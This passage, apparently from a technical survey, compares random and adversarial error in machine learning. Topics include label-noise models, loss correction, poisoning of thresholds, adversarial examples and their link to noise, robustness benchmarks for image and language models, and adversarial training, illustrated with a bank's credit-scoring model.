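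Under adversarial label noise, also known as agnostic noise, the adversary also chooses which records to corrupt, but can still change only their labels. Malicious and nasty noise let the adversary replace a whole record, inputs included. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, define malicious noise as a process that takes the records in turn. For each record, independently with probability $\eta$, the adversary may replace it with anything, knowing the earlier records but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole data set before choosing which records to replace.

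| Kind of noise | Who picks the records | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Chance | The label flips |
| Massart | Chance | The adversary flips the label or leaves it |
| Adversarial label | The adversary | The adversary flips the label |
| Malicious | Chance | The adversary replaces inputs and label |
| Nasty | The adversary | The adversary replaces inputs and label |

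The adversary's power grows down the table, except that adversarial label noise and malicious noise are hard to rank, because the first lets the adversary choose which records to corrupt and the second lets it choose the inputs. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) calls adversarial label noise the strongest model in the literature, while *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) says malicious noise is possibly the strongest. Nasty noise allows everything that either of them allows.

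### Why random flips preserve the best model

Let $E$ be a model's true error, the share of applicants for whom its prediction differs from the true label. The bank can only compute the recorded error, the share for whom the prediction differs from the label on file. If chance flips each label with probability $r$, a prediction disagrees with the file in two cases. Either the prediction is wrong and the label did not flip, or the prediction is right and the label did. So

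$$\text{recorded error} = E(1-r) + (1-E)\,r = r + (1-2r)E.$$

Since $r$ is below one half, $1-2r$ is positive, and the model with the lowest true error also has the lowest recorded error. With $r = 0.1$, models with true errors of 5% and 20% have recorded errors of 14% and 26%. A bank that knows $r$ can also calculate the true error from the recorded error. For the first model, this gives $(0.14 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.05$.

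The flips do make the models harder to tell apart. The gap between these two falls from 15 percentage points to 12, and with $r = 0.4$ it would fall to 3. The bank would then need roughly 25 times as many records to detect the gap as it would without flips.

The derivation assumes that flips are independent of the model's mistakes. Under Massart noise, the flip probability $\eta(x)$ depends on the inputs $x$, and each mistake adds $1-2\eta(x)$ to the recorded error instead of a constant $1-2r$. A perfect model still has the lowest recorded error, because every mistake adds something, but a worse model can now have a lower recorded error than a better one. Suppose model A misclassifies 10% of applicants, all from a group whose labels flip 40% of the time, and model B misclassifies 5%, all from a group whose labels never flip. A's mistakes add 2 percentage points to its recorded error and B's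 add 5, so the bank would prefer A even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

### Loss correction

Finding the model with the fewest mistakes usually takes too much computation, so the bank minimizes a smoother loss. A common choice is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (2020) cites proofs that counting mistakes is robust to random flips but that most standard convex losses (bowl-shaped functions, which are easy to minimize) are not.

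Loss correction restores the robustness when the bank knows the flip rate. Let $\ell(y)$ be the loss if the label is $y$, and $\ell(\bar y)$ the loss if it is the opposite one. The bank replaces $\ell(y)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell(y) - r\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2r}.$$

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying. The log loss is 0.105 if the applicant repaid and 2.303 otherwise. With $r = 0.1$, the corrected loss is −0.169 when the file shows repayment and 2.577 when it shows default. If the applicant repaid, the file shows repayment 90% of the time, and the corrected loss averages $0.9 \times (-0.169) + 0.1 \times 2.577 = 0.105$, the same as with a correct label. The bank therefore minimizes the right quantity on average, though the corrected loss varies more.

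*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the method to many categories. The extended method requires a matrix $T$ of the probabilities that a label flips from each category to each other one, and multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$. It works with any neural network and any loss. However, $T$ contains only one set of probabilities for the whole population, so it cannot describe an adversary who flips the labels of particular applicants.

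### Ten percent of labels around a threshold

Suppose applicants' credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and exactly those with a score of at least 0.5 repay. The bank doesn't know this threshold, so it picks the one whose predictions match as many as possible of 10,000 recorded labels, 10% of which are wrong.

If the label flips were random, a threshold $t$ would have a recorded error of about $0.1 + 0.8\,|t - 0.5|$, which is 10% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.6. About 100 of the 1,000 applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 would have flipped labels. Moving the threshold to 0.6 would make the model's predictions match those 100 labels but contradict the other 900.

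Now suppose an adversary flips all 1,000 labels between 0.5 and 0.6. Everyone below 0.6 appears to default and everyone above appears to repay. A threshold of 0.6 fits the file perfectly but is wrong about 10% of applicants. The correct threshold, 0.5, has a recorded error of 10%. More records would not help, because the file looks the same as a clean file from a population in which 0.6 is the true threshold.

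Loss correction doesn't help either. Correcting with $r = 0.1$ gives an estimated error of 0% for the correct threshold and −12.5% for the wrong one, so the bank still prefers 0.6. A negative error is impossible, so a bank that knew from another source that 10% of labels were wrong would realize that the flips weren't random. Without that knowledge, it would see nothing odd. The adversary can also imitate random noise by flipping 95% of the labels between 0.5 and 0.556 and 5% of the rest. This again flips 10% of all labels, and the file looks like one with a threshold of 0.556 and 5% of its labels flipped at random.

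The true error can reach 20% in the worst case. If the adversary flips half the labels between 0.5 and 0.7, every threshold in that range has a recorded error of 10%, and the bank may pick 0.7. Malicious noise at the same rate can cause less error, because chance picks which records the adversary can replace, and about 90% of the genuine ones survive in every range of scores. The adversary has enough false records to match the genuine ones only between 0.5 and 0.611, since $0.9 \times 0.111 = 0.1$. Massart noise with a limit of 10% leaves the best threshold at 0.5.

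### Linear classifiers and computing time

With one score, the bank can try every threshold. With many inputs, it might use a halfspace, a model that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff. For example, it might predict repayment whenever income minus half of existing debt exceeds 1,500.

The main obstacle here is running time, not the amount of data. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ records, where $d$ is the number of inputs, are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best halfspace under Massart noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search achieves an error of order $\eta$ even under malicious and nasty noise, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows only polynomially.

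Efficient algorithms for halfspaces under random classification noise have existed since the 1990s. One general approach works for any statistical query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through averages. With labels coded as +1 and −1, random flips at rate $r$ shrink the average of any function of the inputs times the label by the factor $1-2r$, so the algorithm can divide by that factor to correct the average. This is attenuation with a known reliability ratio. Under Massart noise, the factor differs between groups of applicants, so dividing by a single number cannot undo the shrinkage.

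Diakonikolas and Kane describe a 2016 result by Amit Daniely on adversarial label noise when the inputs can have any distribution. Assuming that certain computational problems are hard, it implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below one half, which a coin toss achieves, even if some halfspace fits almost all the labels.

From 1988 until 2019, nobody knew an efficient algorithm for Massart noise that could guarantee an error of even 49% when at most 1% of any group's labels flipped. In *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019), Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos presented one that achieves an error of $\eta + \epsilon$ for any distribution of the inputs. The algorithm fits a halfspace to all the data, keeps it only for the region where it works well, and starts again on the rest, which produces a patchwork of halfspaces.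 Chen and colleagues later achieved the same error with a single halfspace.

The algorithm cannot guarantee an error below $\eta$, the highest flip rate for any example. Suppose labels flip 20% of the time for 1% of applicants and never for the others. The best halfspace disagrees with only 0.2% of the recorded labels, but the algorithm guarantees only an error of about 20%. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of $\eta$, even when the best halfspace is nearly perfect. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended this to every polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof relies on the unproven but widely believed assumption that Learning with Errors, the problem of detecting a hidden linear rule behind slightly inaccurate equations,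 takes nearly exponential time.

Massart noise is harder than random noise, even though the adversary can only lower the flip rate below $\eta$. Chen and colleagues explain that algorithms for random noise are tuned to one fixed rate. In their simulation, the inputs came from two clusters with different flip rates, and logistic regression (a standard method that minimizes log loss) found a boundary largely unrelated to the true one. They also varied the noise between demographic groups in a data set on adults' incomes. Adding more noise outside a minority group sometimes made some standard algorithms' predictions for that group much worse.

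### When Massart noise costs no extra data

*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) claims in its subtitle that "Massart is No Harder than Random". The claim requires a margin, meaning that no applicant lies within a distance $\gamma$ of the true boundary after the inputs are scaled to a length of at most 1. It also concerns an error of $\eta + \epsilon$, not the error of the best halfspace plus $\epsilon$. The two targets are the same under random noise at rate $\eta$, but under Massart noise the best halfspace may have an error far below $\eta$.

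Under these conditions, their algorithm needs about $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ records, which matches the best known efficient algorithms for random noise. Earlier algorithms that produced a single halfspace under Massart noise needed about $1/(\gamma^4\epsilon^3)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the number of records needed falls from 80 million to 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) also reports an efficient algorithm that needs a near-optimal number of records.

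The algorithm by Chandrasekaran and colleagues processes one record at a time. When the current halfspace disagrees with a label, the algorithm moves the boundary towards agreement with a weight proportional to $1-\eta$. When they agree, it reinforces the current prediction with a weight proportional to $\eta$. These pushes cancel out where the halfspace disagrees with exactly a fraction $\eta$ of the labels, which is consistent with a guarantee that goes no lower than $\eta$. Records close to the current boundary have more influence.

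For adversarial label noise, a margin helps much less. The best known algorithms need time and data that grow exponentially as the margin or the permitted excess error shrinks. Assumptions about the inputs can help more. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that efficient algorithms exist for both adversarial and Massart noise when the inputs follow a natural distribution, such as the normal. The bank would have to check that its applicants' data approximately follow such a distribution, and an adversary who can alter inputs may interfere with that check.

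### When the adversary can replace whole records

Without assumptions about the data, an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ under malicious noise only if the noise rate is below $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, which is 4.76% for $\epsilon = 5\%$. To see why, suppose 5% of applicants have identical inputs and all repay. At a noise rate of 4.76%, the genuine records of these applicants make up $0.9524 \times 5\% = 4.76\%$ of the file. The adversary gives the 4.76% of records it controls the same inputs and the label "defaulted". The bank then sees equal numbers of both labels and cannot tell which is right.

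Shen shows that the tolerable noise rate need not shrink with $\epsilon$ when the clean data have a margin and come from a mixture of well-behaved clusters. The algorithm gives less weight to records that increase the variance too much, much like the filtering of numerical data. However, the proof covers noise rates only up to $2^{-32}$, or about one record in 4.3 billion, and Shen made little effort to improve this constant. The result therefore matters for its finding about $\epsilon$ rather than as a guarantee a bank could use.

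A nasty adversary can also remove genuine records of its choice. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found that whether this makes learning harder for efficient algorithms depends on what the analyst knows about the inputs.

If an algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. Any class of models that can be learned efficiently under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate, with a relative increase in error of at most 1%. This is because removing genuine records has the same effect as drawing applicants from a different population, and the algorithm already has to cope with any population. The proof then uses the equivalence between adaptive and oblivious adversaries to handle an adversary who has seen the sample.

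If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any factor, such as 100, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy on it under nasty noise at 1/100 of the rate. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

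The construction hides a secret key in the labels of some records, and an algorithm needs the key to predict the other labels. A malicious adversary can add a false copy of a record next to the genuine one, but the two contradict each other, so the algorithm treats that part of the key as missing and reconstructs it from the rest. A nasty adversary replaces the genuine record, which leaves no contradiction for the algorithm to detect. Blanc, Huang and colleagues describe this learning problem as artificial and leave open whether natural problems behave the same way.

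They also prove that the gap is at most about a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that adding two records with identical inputs and opposite labels never changes the result. A malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one against such an algorithm by using one false record to cancel a genuine record and another to replace it. The factor of two cannot be improved, again assuming that one-way functions exist.

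### Models that fit every wrong label

The argument that random flips are harmless assumes that the model does not fit the wrong labels. Large neural networks often fit every training label exactly, which researchers call interpolation, and can still predict new cases well. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) show in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* that such a model can be very easy to fool with slightly altered inputs.

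In the credit-score example, suppose random error flips 100 of 1,000 labels. A model could predict correctly everywhere except at the exact scores of those 100 applicants, where it repeats the wrong label. Its true error on new applicants is almost zero. But if applicants can change their scores by 0.005, about 63% of them are close enough to one of those 100 scores to get a wrong prediction. With 10,000 records and 1,000 random flips, nearly all of them are. With the plain threshold at 0.5, which fits none of the wrong labels, only 1% of applicants are close enough to get a wrong prediction.

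An adversary who placed the 100 wrong points evenly would make all applicants vulnerable, compared with 63% for random flips. If applicants can change their scores by 0.01, random flips make 86% vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal prove more generally that random flips make at least half as large a share of inputs vulnerable as the worst poisoning at the same rate. For this to hold, the random flips need a permitted alteration twice as large and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, and the poisoning must make a substantial share of inputs vulnerable.

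They also prove that once the training set is large enough, at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable for every interpolating model. The required size can be enormous because it depends on how many small regions are needed to cover the input space. For the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, they estimate more than $10^{784}$ images, but experiments had already found the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal show that no better general bound is possible, so the effect in these smaller training sets must come from how neural networks fit data, which their theorem does not cover.

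Real labelling mistakes may do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in two image collections labelled by people, who got about 9% of the labels wrong in one and 40% in the other. In both, random flips at the same rate left the network more vulnerable to altered images than the human mistakes did. The network trained with 9% human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. A likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them.

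Chosen flips sometimes reduce ordinary accuracy little more than random ones do. Paleka and Sanyal cite earlier work in which a few chosen flips substantially raised the error of logistic regression and similar models. Neural networks were surprisingly resistant, and on some data sets chosen flips reduced their accuracy about as much as random ones did. The networks may have seemed resistant only because the attacks were weak.

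### Misrecorded protected attributes

A category can also be an input, such as the gender or ethnic group on a loan application. Banks may need these protected attributes to check that a model treats groups similarly. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, study an adversary who sees all the training data and changes the protected attribute in a share $\eta$ of the records.

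One measure of fairness is the statistical rate, the lowest share of favourable predictions in any group divided by the highest. If a model approves 40% of men and 32% of women, the rate is 0.8. A few false entries can distort it badly when a group is small. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority and the model approves 20 of them. If an adversary records 10 of the rejected minority applicants as members of another group, changing 1% of all records, the minority's approval rate appears to rise from 50% to 67%. In a group of 400 with 200 approvals, the same change raises the approval rate only to 51%.

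Celis and colleagues therefore search only among models that give enough favourable predictions in every group. Suppose that, in each group, the people who get a favourable prediction from the best fair model make up at least a share $\lambda$ of the whole population. Then the error of Celis and colleagues' model exceeds that of the best fair model by at most about $2\eta$, and its statistical rate falls short of the target by at most order $\eta/\lambda$. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee both accuracy and fairness without some such lower limit $\lambda$.

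The general guarantee is weak unless very few attributes are wrong. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a target of 0.8, their formula guarantees a statistical rate of about 0.73 when 0.1% of the attributes are wrong, but no positive rate when 1% are. They also give a tighter guarantee for analysts who know more about each group.

The method did much better than this in experiments. The main test used 1,000 artificial records from two equally large groups, with a target statistical rate of 0.8. The adversary looked for people in one group whom the best fair model correctly rejected by a wide margin, and recorded them as members of the other group. Celis and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one designed for random errors, and gave the earlier method the exact error rate in each group.

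| Share of attributes changed | Accuracy, method for random errors | Accuracy, method for adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.985 |
| 3% | 0.859 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.799 | 0.999 |

Both methods kept the statistical rate close to 0.8. An ordinary model with no fairness requirement also had an accuracy of 1.00 and a rate of 0.8 throughout, because the data already met the target. So all of the lost accuracy came from correcting for the wrong kind of error. The loss varied a good deal over the 50 runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

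A test on real data gave less clear-cut results. It used 6,172 records from COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, with gender as the protected attribute and 3.5% of the entries changed. Against the same kind of adversary, the new method had a statistical rate of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.87 and 0.65 for the best alternative and 0.80 and 0.67 for the ordinary model. Against an adversary who changed the records of people whom the best fair model wrongly rejected, one of the methods for random errors had a higher statistical rate than the new method (0.97 versus 0.91) but a lower accuracy (0.57 versus 0.61). Neither adversary was the worst possible. When the changes were random, the new method achieved a similar balance of accuracy and fairness to the methods designed for random errors.

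## Altered inputs at prediction time

Suppose the bank has trained its model on correct records, and only the data on a new applicant are wrong. The error cannot change the model, but it can flip the decision if it is large enough. When a model has many inputs, random errors usually have to be far larger to do so than changes chosen by an adversary who knows the model.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

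A linear classifier, or halfspace, approves the applicant if the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is positive, where $w$ lists the weights on the inputs and $b$ sets the cutoff. Changing the inputs by $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Let $\|\delta\|$ be the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it reaches this maximum only when $\delta$ is proportional to $w$. The smallest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length

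$$D = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

Under the earlier rule, income minus half of existing debt must exceed 1,500, so an applicant with an income of 2,000 and debts of 1,200 falls short by 100. Since $\|w\| = \sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.118$, $D = 100/1.118 \approx 89$. The applicant can reach the cutoff by reporting 80 more income and 40 less debt, whereas changing income alone would require reporting 100 more.

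Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. In the other half, a change must typically be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as $D$ to reach the boundary, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This is because the squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the vector's component along $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size.

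The factor is only 1.4 with two inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d = 150{,}528$ and the factor is about 388. If an adversary can flip the decision with a change of length 1, a random change of length 388 flips it about 16% of the time, and a random change of length 100 flips it about once in 20,000 tries.

Random changes to the inputs largely cancel, as the clerk's slips do in an average. If all $d$ weights have the same size $a$ and each input may change by $\varepsilon$, an adversary can make every change push the score the same way, shifting it by $da\varepsilon$. Changes with random signs typically shift it by only $\sqrt{d}\,a\varepsilon$.

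### Curved boundaries and partly random changes

Earlier work had established the $\sqrt{d}$ relation for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries and to an intermediate case that they call semi-random noise. Chance picks $m$ directions, and the adversary then looks for the smallest harmful change that combines only those directions. Its length is about

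$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; D.$$

The adversary can use only the part of $w$ that lies within the $m$ random directions, which on average accounts for $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$. With 1% of the dimensions, the adversary needs a change 10 times the minimum, compared with 388 times for a single random direction in the image. Similarly, in a loan model with 400 equally weighted inputs, an applicant who can alter only four of them needs a change 10 times as long as someone who can alter all 400.

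The theorem gives upper and lower limits that hold with high probability. For a linear classifier and at least 250 random directions, both limits are within about 15% of the formula's value. For a single direction, they are much farther apart because some directions run almost parallel to the classifier's boundary.

A curved boundary must be nearly flat for the formula to hold. To measure this, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and fits entirely on one side. They define the curvature $\kappa$ as 1 divided by the smallest such radius, over all boundary points and both sides. The condition is

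$$\kappa D \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta} \cdot \frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and close to 1 when $m$ is large. With 1% of the dimensions, the radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. With one random direction in the image, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance. The condition applies to each boundary between two classes, so sharp corners where several boundaries meet do not violate it.

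They tested the formula on four image classifiers: a small network, LeNet, trained once on handwritten digits and once on small photographs, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on the ImageNet photographs. For 1,000 images per classifier, they compared the smallest semi-random change they could find with the size the formula predicted. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every share of the dimensions they tested, from 25% down to 1%. They did not tabulate results for a single random direction. They judged the curvature from two-dimensional slices because it is hard to measure in so many dimensions.

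Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later reported that similar formulas accurately predict how deep networks respond to fully random noise. They also show that the factor is not always $\sqrt{d}$. If the limit applies to the change in each input and the weights point in a random direction, the factor is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 310 for the image. If the model uses only one input, adversarial error has no advantage over random error, because there are no other errors to cancel against.

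Random errors can also do more harm when they are correlated. If a flickering lamp makes all the pixels brighter or darker together, and the model relies on overall brightness, the errors point along $w$. A random flicker can then do almost as much harm as an adversary's change of the same length.

### When the model predicts an amount

If the bank predicts first-year repayment instead of a yes or no, there is no boundary to cross, and the harm grows gradually with the size of the change. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, calculate the minimax risk when the training data are correct but an adversary may move each future input by up to $r$. For squared error and a function with at least one derivative, it is of order

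$$r^2 + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the function and the inputs range from 0 to 1. The second term is the ordinary cost of learning from $n$ records, and the first does not depend on $n$.

With one input, $\beta = 2$ and 10,000 records, the two terms are equal at $r = 0.025$, ignoring constants. Smaller changes add little to the ordinary error. If $r = 0.1$, an error of about 0.01 remains however much data the bank collects, because even the true function gives a different answer when the input is altered. With a million records, the two terms are equal at $r = 0.004$, so smaller attacks can noticeably harm the more accurate model.

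### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an altered input that makes a model fail, especially when a person would hardly notice the change. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such inputs should be expected, given how often models fail on noisy images.

Suppose a model classifies an image correctly, but fails on a share $\mu$ of copies with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value. For a linear model, only the noise along $w$ matters, and it also has standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance to the boundary must then be

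$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $D$ is 0.23. A small colour image with 3,072 values typically moves by $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$ under this noise. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Cutting the error rate to one in a billion would increase $D$ only to 0.60.

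The argument assumes that noise does not change the correct label, that the model sometimes makes errors on noisy copies of the image, and that the boundary is roughly flat near the image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not require a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than the original. For any model with a 1% error rate in this noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of 0.23 from an error.

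The original image can be much further from an error than a typical noisy copy is. If a model failed only on images more than 5.71 from the original, it would fail on about 1% of noisy copies, and the median copy would be only 0.17 from an error. So errors on noisy images do not logically imply errors close to the clean image, and the argument depends on the shape of real models' decision boundaries.

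Ford and colleagues checked this shape on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to mislead the model. Most results were close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. However, a search for any wrong label found another class at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error in noise can be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind. A network trained to resist altered images of digits was an exception. It withstood small changes but did no better in noise.

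The argument also takes the errors in noise as given and does not explain why the boundary is so close to ordinary images. Fitting wrong training labels is one known cause. For a synthetic data set, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) derives a bound implying that a model can become much more robust only by lowering its error rate. This may not hold for natural images.

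### Patterns that are real but fragile

Some researchers think the boundary is close because models use patterns that really predict the label but that small changes can reverse. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels averages 0.03 in pictures of cats and −0.03 in pictures of dogs, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. One pixel is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign identifies 99.9% of the animals correctly.

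If an adversary lowers every pixel of each cat picture by 0.06, the average pixel value falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and the model gets nearly all the cats wrong. Random changes of ±0.06 to the pixels typically move the average by only 0.0006. The pattern the model learned holds in every new unaltered picture, and a model that ignored it would lose accuracy, so the model did not make a mistake in learning it.

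This view is compatible with the geometric argument. The cat model is linear, so the formula linking errors in noise to distance applies to it exactly. The formula gives the distance to the nearest error, and the fragile pattern explains why that distance is short.

If different models learn the same fragile patterns, an image altered to fool one should often fool another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, found mixed results for three models that answer questions about images. On questions that all three had originally answered correctly, changes designed against SkiLa cut Monet's accuracy to zero on one benchmark but left it at 97% on another. SkiLa and Monet were built from the same base model, so even the successful transfer is weak evidence that models in general learn the same fragile patterns.

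### What a test with random noise can certify

Suppose a tester adds noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to a small image 10,000 times, and the model is right every time. The tester can be 95% confident that the error rate under this noise is below 0.03%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 0.34 away, about one sixteenth of the length of a typical noisy change. A million successful trials would raise this only to 0.45. Without flatness the test sets no minimum distance at all, because an error region can be close to the image but too thin for random noise to hit. (Randomized smoothing does obtain guarantees from noise, but for a new model that takes a vote over many noisy copies.)

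A result for one kind of noise does not carry over to another. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines robustness to random error relative to a chosen distribution of changes, and that choice can matter a good deal. In the *PRBench* tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), an ordinary image classifier kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 31% under normal noise of the same nominal size. Ford and colleagues trained a model on noisy images and found that it classified 57% of very noisy photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 10% on the same photographs after ordinary JPEG compression, which a person can hardly detect.

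A tester who cares about accidents should therefore use the errors that occur in practice. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests how naturally occurring corruptions affect models that process images and text, and reports that these corruptions can account for most of the risk of rare failures even without an attacker. For a model that controls a robot, *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports average failure rates of 48% under normal noise and 85% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. An optimized patch on the robot's arm caused failure every time, but the sizes of the three changes were not comparable.

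Testing a model on inputs with random noise can reveal a bad defence with little effort. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that later attacks had defeated, and none of them improved accuracy on noisy inputs either. But a model that is accurate on noisy inputs may still have no protection against an adversary.

### Random and worst-case changes on recent models

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. An ordinary version classified 94.9% of unaltered images correctly and kept 97.6% of those correct answers under random changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel value. A version trained on random noise kept 99.1%. Under the strongest attack in the benchmark, both versions were 0.0% accurate, while a third version, trained on worst-case changes, was 46% accurate.

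A weak attack can fail to reveal this vulnerability. Another version, trained to do well on the worst of several random changes, had 42% accuracy under a ten-step attack but 0% under a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues compared random and optimized changes to images, limiting both to 4 units on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can reason in words, and three models derived from it that reason mostly in internal vectors. They ran the random test 50 times, each time moving every pixel value up or down by exactly 4. The attack took 50 steps and used the model's parameters to choose each one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 100 questions from V*, a visual benchmark.

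| Model | Unaltered | Random change, on average | Correct under all 50 random changes | Optimized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42 | 39 | 29 | 8.7 |
| LVR | 72 | 70 | 64 | 0.3 |
| Monet | 70 | 69 | 61 | 3.3 |
| SkiLa | 73 | 69 | 64 | 6.3 |

The averages under random change count only questions that the model answered correctly without any change. Trying 50 random changes and keeping the most harmful is a crude attack, but it does far less damage than 50 informed steps. The gap was narrower on another benchmark, MMStar, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30% under all 50 random changes and 18% under the optimized one.

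Much of the difference between adversarial and random error depended on what the adversary knew about the model. In a separate test of LVR, an attack that could see the model's answer probabilities but not its parameters reduced accuracy from 71% to 57% with 50 queries and to 49% with 300. Fifty random changes had reduced it to 59%, and the attack with full access had reduced it to 3%.

Random noise can also undo part of an attack. For CLIP models, which match images with text, *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that adding strong random noise to adversarial images restored much of the lost accuracy, while accuracy on clean images fell only gradually. Weak noise had little effect. An adversary who expects the added noise can try to choose changes that still work despite it.

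Text has no equally natural way to measure a small change, so the $\sqrt{d}$ relation does not directly apply. Chen and colleagues instead put a few words or symbols in front of school mathematics problems without changing the answers. With irrelevant facts such as "A week has 7 days" added, the billion-parameter Llama 3.2 kept 73% of its correct answers on average, and CODI, a version of the same model that reasons in internal vectors, kept 64%. Optimized prefixes of five tokens (words or word fragments) left Llama with 62% of its original accuracy but CODI with only 7%. The gap between the models was therefore much larger when an adversary chose the added text.

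## Training and certifying models against the worst input error

A bank that expects altered inputs can train its model on altered records. It can add random errors to the records, which is called noise injection, or make the most harmful permitted change to each one, which is called adversarial training. The two methods penalize the model's weights differently, and neither recovers the true coefficients.

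### What each kind of change adds to the loss

Suppose a linear model with weights $w$ on $d$ inputs misses the outcome of some record by a residual $r$. Changing the inputs by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $w \cdot \delta$, so the squared loss becomes $(r - w\cdot\delta)^2$. If $\delta$ has length $t$ and a random direction, $w \cdot \delta$ averages zero and its square averages $t^2\|w\|^2/d$. An adversary instead chooses the direction that enlarges the residual most. The two losses are

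$$r^2 + \frac{t^2\|w\|^2}{d} \quad\text{and}\quad \big(|r| + t\|w\|\big)^2.$$

With $r = 1$, $\|w\| = 1$, $t = 0.5$ and $d = 100$, they are 1.0025 and 2.25.

Expanding the worst-case loss gives $r^2 + 2t|r|\|w\| + t^2\|w\|^2$. The last term is $d$ times the random penalty. The middle term has no random counterpart, because random changes shrink a residual as often as they enlarge it. The middle term matters most when the changes are small. At $t = 0.01$, the adversary adds 0.0201 to the loss, while a random change adds 0.000001 on average.

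Noise injection amounts to ridge regression when the model is linear and the noise is independent with the same variance in every input. Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared residuals plus a multiple of $\|w\|^2$, which keeps the weights small. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this result to neural networks. With squared error and a small amount of noise, the penalty depends on how steeply the network's output changes with its inputs, which for a linear model is given by the weights.

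### Ridge and lasso penalties

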